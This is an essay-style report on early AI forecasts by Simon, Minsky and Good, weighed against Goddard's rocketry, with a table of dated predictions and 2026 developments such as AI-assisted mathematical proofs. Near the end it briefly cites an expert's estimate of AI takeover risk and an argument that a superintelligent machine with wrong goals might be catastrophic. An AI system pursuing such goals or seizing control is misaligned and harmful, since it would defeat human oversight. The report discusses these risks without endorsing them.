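The way people searched for forecasts adds another bias. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts made by individuals and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first researchers, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The contractors' employer had close ties to the futurists. Muehlhauser therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in these dates, and that warning applies to the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

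He also concluded that the early hype was real, but that later writers often exaggerated it. His main examples were Simon's line about machines doing any work "that a man can do" and the quotation in *Life*. Michie's survey supports this conclusion better than any collection of published forecasts can, because it included people who would never have published a forecast.

### The dated forecasts, one by one

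The table leaves out the disputed *Life* quotation and forecasts without a date.

| Forecast | Date implied | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 2026, 59 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of real aesthetic value | 1967 | Perhaps the 1990s, but critics have no agreed test |
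| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology take the form of programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Wiener's friends, 1959: master-level chess | 1969 to 1984 | 1983, in time |
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | The 2020s, if language models count |
| Simon, 1960: machines capable of any work a person can do | 1980 | Has not happened |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Our lifetime" | Had not happened when he died in 2016 |
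| Good, 1962: explosive development in science | 1978 | Not by 1978; people disagree about whether it has begun |
| Minsky, 1964: reasonable conversation | 1974 | About 2022, 48 years late |
| Minsky, 1964: smarter than people in many ways | About 1994 | Too vague to score |
| Samuel, 1964: businessmen discuss problems with computers | About 1984 | About 2023, 39 years late |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | End of 2000 | Has not happened |
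| Minsky, 1967: few compartments of intellect left out | About 1992 to 1997 | Not by 1997; much closer in 2026 |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Has not happened |

Only one of these forecasts clearly came true on time. Wiener's friends predicted that machines would reach master level at chess in 10 to 25 years, and a machine called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States after about 24 years.

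The computer chess champion that Simon had predicted arrived in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov's title was not at stake, but Simon's prediction had made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing. McCarthy had expected even master-level play to require programs that recognised the patterns good players see. Deep Blue won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second, which was close to Samuel's prediction that a computer champion would win through memory, accuracy and speed.

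Simon's forecast came true, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so it didn't bring a human-level machine much closer. People who had expected chess to lead to general intelligence had committed the "first-step fallacy" of treating success with a simple system as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. Muehlhauser found the phrase in a 1982 *Fortune* article that criticized researchers for often making this mistake.

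Simon wrote that a computer would "discover and prove" an "important" theorem, and how to judge that forecast depends on how those words are read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem was important, but they devised the proof and the computer checked the cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. The program found the proof by itself, but few people outside the subject had heard of the conjecture.

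As recently as 2025, the results were mostly modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts how mathematicians tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months of work.

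In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each. There were rumours about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The result meets Simon's description better than any earlier one, because people had asked the question but did not know the answer, so the machine had to discover the answer as well as prove it.

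### The position in December 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

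Alpöge and Claude both deserve credit. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting with a simpler problem and moving to a setting where two ideas might work together, and he says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This looks more like Licklider's partnership between people and computers than a machine working alone.

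Almost nobody could have predicted the date of the proof, even that summer. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an earlier, failed attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did raise the proportion of cases for which mathematicians could show that the hypothesis holds, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Three months later the hypothesis was proved in full. Armstrong and colleagues had chosen a good example of something hard to forecast, although they are unlikely to have expected a machine to prove the hypothesis before anyone had built one at the human level.

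Current models are not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because people still direct much of the work. It is harder to tell whether his intelligence explosion has begun, since that depends on how much machines contribute to designing better machines.

Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about how much AI speeds up its own development. In October 2026 the company reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview covered by The News International that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

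Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from its models just to keep up the same pace. The models would then be contributing to their own improvement without causing an intelligence explosion, as in the series of machines whose gains keep shrinking.

Experts' forecasts still differ widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in November 2026 a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that month that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before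 2029 at about 20%. His middle estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040.

These three were predicting different things, which accounts for some of the difference. Definitions can change a forecast by decades. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the one in a survey the year before. They also warn that forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check their methods against. The early forecasts are a partial exception, but they can show only that some people were too hopeful.

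### Wrong or early

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists Simon and Newell's chess forecast, Simon's and Good's forecasts from 1965 and Minsky's from 1967 as "closed (falsified)". It is right about the dates, and the dates made these forecasts useful. A person who planned in 1957 for a computer chess champion in 1967 would have been thirty years too early.

But the list has some faults. It includes the *Life* quotation as one of Minsky's predictions, although he immediately denied saying it. It dates Simon's forecast about work to 1965, when he reprinted it, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. More importantly, a list of incorrect predictions that machines would succeed can't show how often predictions of failure were wrong. Lighthill's remark about handwriting would belong on a list of wrong predictions of failure, as would Dreyfus's claim that no digital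 computer could behave intelligently.

Someone who thinks the forecasters were early rather than simply wrong can point to the predicted events that eventually happened. Computers were expected to do each of these things within 10 years, but took 40 to beat the world chess champion, 69 to produce an important theorem, and about 58 to hold a reasonable conversation. The forecasters were too hopeful by a factor of about four to seven in these cases, but they correctly identified things computers would be able to do, at a time when many educated people thought the idea absurd.

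This defence works only for forecasts that have come true. Nobody has yet built an ultraintelligent machine, or one that can do all the work a person can do, so anyone who calls those forecasts early is predicting that somebody will. The proofs of 2026 make that more plausible than it was in 2006, when 41% of the people questioned at Dartmouth answered "never". They don't show how long it will take, and estimates from the people who build these machines still differ by more than a decade.

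## How well the comparison with Goddard holds

Goddard's fastest rocket of 1935 reached about one thirty-sixth of the speed it would have needed to escape from the Earth, and 34 years later people walked on the Moon. Good and Simon may likewise have been early rather than wrong, but the comparison supports that view only if their reasons were similar to the ones that made Goddard right.

### Who made the comparison

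Nobody in the 1960s seems to have explicitly compared the forecasts about computers with Goddard's, although several people came close. In November 1957, six weeks after the first Sputnik went into orbit, Simon told his audience that he could hardly shock them in an age of "nuclear fission and prospective interplanetary travel". He meant only that people had got used to surprises, and he didn't mention Goddard. Dreyfus (1965) quotes the line near the start of his critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

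In *Hazards of Prophecy*, part of his book *Profiles of the Future*, Arthur C. Clarke (1962) complained that distinguished scientists had made fun of would-be astronauts years or even decades after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Hermann Oberth worked out the principles of space travel. The book also forecasts thinking machines, but Clarke does not seem to have used Goddard to defend that forecast. In his 1968 Playboy essay he instead compared thinking machines to airplanes, which fly better than birds although they are made of very different materials.

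Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway knew about both rockets and computers. MacGowan worked at the US Army Missile Command and Ordway at an astronautics research company, according to *Is anybody out there?* (Malamud, 1967), a review of their book on life elsewhere in the universe. In *Intelligence in the universe*, MacGowan and Ordway (1966) asserted "without reservation" that a general-purpose digital computer can think by any definition of thinking, as long as the definition is explicit. Clarke quoted this and called the last condition "the joker". Whoever writes the definition still has to do the hardest part, which is to say exactly what thinking is. This argument is about definitions and has nothing to do with the history of rockets.

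Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, also preferred the comparison with airplanes. *Remembering Ed Fredkin* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a 1977 interview in which he said that people did not have to understand everything about man to build a machine that thinks better. "We still don't understand feathers," he said, "but we can fly." Campaigne had made the same point in 1964. The point is a good reply to the claim that engineers must first understand the brain, but it isn't about a forecaster who was wrongly ridiculed. Minsky, McCarthy and Good do not seem to have compared themselves with Goddard either, so that comparison probably came later.

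### What the argument can prove

The argument is roughly that experts once dismissed a sound forecast about rockets because the first rockets were weak, so the weakness of the first intelligent programs was no reason to dismiss the forecasts of Simon, Minsky and Good.

The history in this argument is only partly right. When the *Times* mocked Goddard in 1920, he had not yet flown the kind of rocket he was proposing. The editorial writer, a journalist rather than an expert, based the criticism on the mistaken belief that rockets cannot work in a vacuum, not on the weakness of Goddard's devices. The Smithsonian, which had experts, had already given Goddard $5,000.

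Still, the conclusion is correct, though limited. Nearly every new machine is weak at first, whether or not it later succeeds. Suppose 100 inventors build weak prototypes and ten of them eventually succeed. Knowing that a particular prototype is weak doesn't change its one-in-ten chance of success. The comparison removes an objection to the forecasts about computers but doesn't make them more likely to be true, so a forecaster needs other evidence for them.

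### The size of the gap

Goddard's other evidence was a calculation based on the exhaust speed he had measured. He worked out that a powder rocket would need 602 pounds at launch for every pound it sent away from the Earth. A rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen, launched from 15,000 feet, would need 43.5 pounds. The rocket that launched Apollo 11 weighed about 6.5 million pounds and sent roughly 100,000 pounds toward the Moon, or about 65 pounds for each pound sent. The comparison is inexact because Apollo's first stage burned kerosene and took off from near sea level. Goddard's figure was still close, and he calculated it fifty years earlier, when he had fired nothing larger than a small steel chamber.

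The computer scientists had nothing like this. Good could estimate the size of a brain from the number of neurons and how often they fire, but he didn't know what program would make a machine of that size intelligent. Even his estimate of the price of an artificial neuron rose from 5 cents to $10 in three years.

Good (1962) also tried to work out which unsolved problems depended on one another. He thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both required a deep analysis of meaning. This was a sensible guess, and language models did turn out to be good at both. But someone can know that two problems are linked without knowing how long they will take to solve.

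Around 1980, when a very good computer had 8 megabytes of memory and cost about $500,000, Greenspun told Fredkin that research on artificial intelligence was pointless because computers would have to be 1,000 times better. By the 2010s, ordinary laptops had 8 gigabytes of memory, 1,000 times as much, but they were not intelligent because nobody yet knew what program to run on them.

In 1919, spaceflight already had its basic physics from Isaac Newton but lacked money and engineering. Artificial intelligence lacked basic ideas as well as money and engineering. McCarthy's remark that the work needed its Einsteins before its Manhattan Project describes this difference well.

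Goddard gave no date, and any date would probably have been badly wrong, because he thought only some preliminary experiments remained. Simon, Minsky and Good knew much less about the size of their task but gave dates anyway. So the comparison supports at most their claim that such machines were possible.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke distinguished two ways of being wrong about what is possible. One, which he called a failure of nerve, is refusing to accept what the known facts already show to be possible. His examples were the scientists who laughed at space travel and the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that people could not fly when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke wrote that such critics lacked "the courage that their scientific convictions should have given them".

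In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars were made of. Within a few decades, scientists were learning this by splitting starlight with a spectroscope. Clarke thought nobody could blame Comte for failing to imagine this instrument.

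People who doubted the machine forecasts could see one important fact, that brains are physical objects and can think. Even Dreyfus accepted this in 1965. He granted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. But he objected that nobody knew the equations for the brain, and that solving the equations for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. This was a reasonable objection given the computers of 1965. Taube came closer to the *Times* writer's kind of mistake when he used Gödel's theorem to argue that computers could not be intelligent.

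Most of the doubts were about whether and when the existing methods would work, and the vital facts for judging that were missing. Nobody knew in 1965 that a very large neural network could learn to hold a conversation by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Someone who thought computers would never talk sensibly therefore showed, at worst, a failure of imagination.

Clarke admitted to one of these himself. In a passage from a later edition of the book, reproduced in Arsov (2025), he recalled when newspapers set their pages in molten lead. He wrote that if someone had told him then that he would be able to find any word in a text instantly and display it in dozens of typefaces, he would have protested that "no imaginable technology" could do it.

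### The wait and the money

A probe reached the Moon 40 years after Goddard's paper, and people landed there 50 years after it. Good first described an intelligence explosion 67 years ago, and nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine. The longer wait doesn't refute him, because it depends on how much money and effort people put in as well as on how hard the problem is.

Rockets got most of their money because armies wanted them. Peenemünde spent thousands of times as much as Goddard had, and after the war progress toward space depended on what governments thought they needed. According to Boing Boing (2002), the physicist Freeman Dyson said in a talk that he and his colleagues had expected to go to the Moon, but "nothing happened for 15 years" until Sputnik. Wilson lists three aims behind the first satellites: building intercontinental missiles, finding safer ways to spy, and exploring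 space. Clarke thought atomic power, too, might have taken most of a century without the pressure of war.

Dreyfus reports that five American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. That is more than 1,400 times the $11,000 that Goddard's initial work cost, and it mainly bought a much better understanding of how complicated language is. This weakens the argument that computer scientists only lacked the kind of funding the Germans had at Peenemünde. Papert made a similar argument in 1968, when he compared their budgets with that of the Moon project. Money helped the Germans because they knew what to spend it on, such as bigger pumps and stronger engines, but the translation researchers had no design that would work if they enlarged it.

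The comparison also does not support the idea of an intelligence explosion, because rockets do not design better rockets. Chess Daily News' *The Machine Age*, written around 2011, sets Simon's chess forecast beside the Apollo programme. It describes Apollo as a spectacular success that also marked "the end of progress", because nobody had gone more than 400 miles from the Earth since 1975. Anyone who took the Moon landing as a sign that people would expand into space ever faster would have been wrong.

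### Choosing the forecaster who was right

People remember Goddard because rockets reached the Moon, but *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay about the Dartmouth workshop, advises judging a forecast by what people knew at the time. Goddard does well by this standard, because a careful reader in 1920 could have checked his arithmetic and read about his tests in a vacuum. Someone reading Simon carefully in 1958 could have checked that the Logic Theory program proved 38 theorems, but had no way to conclude from this that a computer would become world chess champion. Muehlhauser, who read both sides with the benefit of hindsight, guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, though he isn't confident.

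Some forecasts about spaceflight also failed. In 1958 an American defence agency issued a contract for a 4,000-ton spaceship driven by nuclear bombs exploding behind it. Dyson planned to visit Saturn in it by 1970, but the ship never flew. Decades later he still believed it could have worked, and he may have been right about the physics.

Charles Babbage is another possible comparison. He worked out the principles of automatic computing in the early 19th century, and the British government gave him £17,000, but he never finished his engine. Clarke blamed the engineering of the time, which could not produce precise enough gears. Babbage's ideas were sound, but machines that used them took about another century to arrive.

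Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, used an argument much like the comparison with Goddard. In 1960 he pointed out that most people had thought three years earlier that his program would not exist by 1960. He then wrote that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. In 1965, Dreyfus described this prediction as having already failed completely. The doubters' mistake about geometry was poor evidence that they were wrong about number theory.

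A forecast also should not count as early just because it eventually comes true. Dreyfus noted that physicists eventually turned lead into gold by changing the nuclei of its atoms. The alchemists were right that it was possible, but anyone who funded them in 1500 would have wasted the money.

### Dreyfus's tree-climber

Dreyfus used the Moon to make the opposite point from the comparison with Goddard. He was replying to Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, editors of an anthology of papers on artificial intelligence, who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb to the top of a tree would have made "tangible progress" on a trip to the Moon. At the end of the report he imagined the man inching up the last branches and resenting anyone who told him to come down, when he would have done better to climb down and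 perhaps discover fire and the wheel.

The climber commits the first-step fallacy, like the people who expected chess programs to lead to general intelligence. The idea, and apparently the name, came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a 1960 paper that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel explained why early researchers had thought machine translation was close. They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed".

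Suppose researchers have 100 problems to solve and finish 90 in the first year. At that rate, the last ten should take about six weeks. But if each of those ten is a hundred times as hard as the earlier ones, they will take about eleven years. The researchers can't tell which is true from the number of problems they have solved.

However, many trees are taller than the 41 feet that Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket reached, so height alone would have favored the climber. A climber can go no higher than the top of the tree, while Goddard could calculate how much higher a rocket would go with a better mass ratio or a faster exhaust. To decide whether an early program was more like the climber or the rocket, people needed to know what would happen when they made it bigger.

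Results were often discouraging for programs that searched by rules of thumb, because the number of possibilities grew faster than computing power could. But Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of these methods. He thought that good chess required more than "counting out" moves, but Deep Blue later beat the world champion mainly that way. He also wrongly concluded that computers would need to be "of an entirely different sort" to handle ordinary language.

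The Mark I Perceptron is the best counterpart to Goddard's rocket, because it was a very small version of something that eventually worked. Its critics also came closest to the mistake that the comparison warns against. In 1969 Minsky, though he was one of the boldest forecasters, published a book with Papert proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for such research soon fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites. Unlike the *Times* writer, Minsky and Papert had their facts right, but their proofs were about simple networks, and people lost interest in larger and more complicated ones as well.

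But Rosenblatt had no equation like Goddard's. Nobody in 1960 could calculate what a network a billion times as large would do, so supporting him was a much bigger gamble than supporting Goddard.

### Brooks's airplanes

Rodney Brooks usually predicts that human-level machines will take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert expects. He has made a more detailed version of the tree-climber argument. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written about 2020, he compared early research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected deep learning to change the world as much as airplanes had. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, which no improvement to an airplane will make it able to reach, so people will have to invent the equivalent of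 a rocket.

Brooks added that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth were twice as wide and just as dense, he wrote, chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit. The escape speed would double to about 22.4 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second would then need a fuelled mass about 160 times its empty mass, up from about 13 times. On an equally dense planet four times as wide as the Earth, the ratio would be about 26,000.

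Goddard knew his rocket would leave from Earth, so he knew which number applied, but someone trying to build a human-level machine doesn't know whether the equivalent number is 13 or 26,000. Brooks observed that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. By his account, the forecasters of 1960 were less like Goddard than like someone who watched a firework in 1820 and predicted a trip to the Moon, correctly but mostly by luck.

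This is a strong objection to the comparison with Goddard, but a weaker argument that current methods will fail. Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. An airplane can't reach the Moon because its wings and engines need air, but nobody has shown that neural networks depend on something that will run out before they reach the human level. Neural networks have also improved a great deal since he wrote the essay.

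A reader of the essay objected that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, whereas a partly intelligent machine can be very useful and can teach its makers more about minds. The reader suggested comparing artificial intelligence with chemistry instead. Chemists gradually made more and more complicated molecules of living things, which people had once thought required a vital force to make. This is a fair point, although a step can be useful and informative without leading to the final goal.

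In November 2026, Brooks made a more cautious argument. *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026) describes how steam engines pumped out mines from 1712, then drove factories, ships and trains, and generated electricity from 1884, but were the wrong technology for airplanes and rockets. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may also reach their limits, but says nobody knows when, or how far they can go first. This is easier to defend than his earlier claim that a hundred years of improvements would not be enough.

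Even if Brooks is right, a new method might use a lot of the old one. Goddard gave his rockets a nozzle shaped like a steam turbine's, though they did not run on steam. Brooks also makes the opposite point, that technologies often fail for decades before they work. Steam engines were in use for 57 years before the improvement that made them efficient enough for general use. Goddard's small rockets are another good example.

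### Hattiangadi and Häggström

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, thinks there is no rational basis for worrying that machines will become smarter than people. Her colleague Olle Häggström quotes her argument at length and rejects it in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). She said in a video that predictions of such machines by 2030 depend on the idea that machines will soon build machines smarter than themselves. She argued that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do this, because nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than people. "If they did, they would have done that already," she said. She concluded that the idea is purely speculative.

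Häggström replies that this argument would apply equally to every future technology, because the only fact it uses about intelligent machines is that they don't exist yet. Economists would have no rational basis for predicting growth, because they are counting on inventions that nobody has made. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". By Hattiangadi's reasoning he was justified, even though Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, warning of atomic bombs, would also have had no rational basis.

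Goddard's case supports Häggström's side because it shows that a person can know something is possible without knowing how to make it. In 1919 Goddard didn't know how to build a Moon rocket. He planned to fire powder cartridges in a chamber that was far too heavy, and he had barely considered steering. Yet he had excellent reasons to think that such a rocket was possible, and he knew roughly how much it would have to weigh.

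People can also know how to build something without having built it. Babbage understood his engine but couldn't get it made. And engineers can build a machine without being able to list its operations. They train a neural network by adjusting its connections until its answers improve, and nobody writes down the steps it ends up following. Papert made a similar point in 1968, when he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as evidence that no algorithm could do the job.

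But Goddard's case also supports part of what Hattiangadi said. Goddard could forecast without a workable design because he had a well-tested law of physics and his own measurements. There is no such law for how good a machine has to be at design to start an intelligence explosion, or for how quickly the improvements would get harder to find. That is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who is confident about 2030. Häggström recommends recent research on whether automating AI development would lead to a superintelligent machine. He concedes that this work is partly speculative but says it also has an empirical basis.

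The lack of a law makes the probability hard to estimate, but that doesn't mean it is small. Someone who is sure that no such machine will exist by 2030 is also claiming to know how hard it is to build. Häggström notes that Hattiangadi's conclusion could mean either that the probability is insignificant or that people should ignore the possibility however probable it is. Her argument doesn't show that the probability is insignificant, and it would be strange to ignore a serious danger regardless of its probability.

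Mistakes with rockets were usually survivable. After one of Goddard's rockets crashed in Auburn in 1929, he moved to New Mexico and kept working. Häggström points out that trial and error has worked well for inventors because, even when one dies in a crash, others can learn from it and improve the design. He thinks a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals might leave nobody to try again. That would be a reason to take the forecast seriously, even for people who think it is much less certain than Goddard's.
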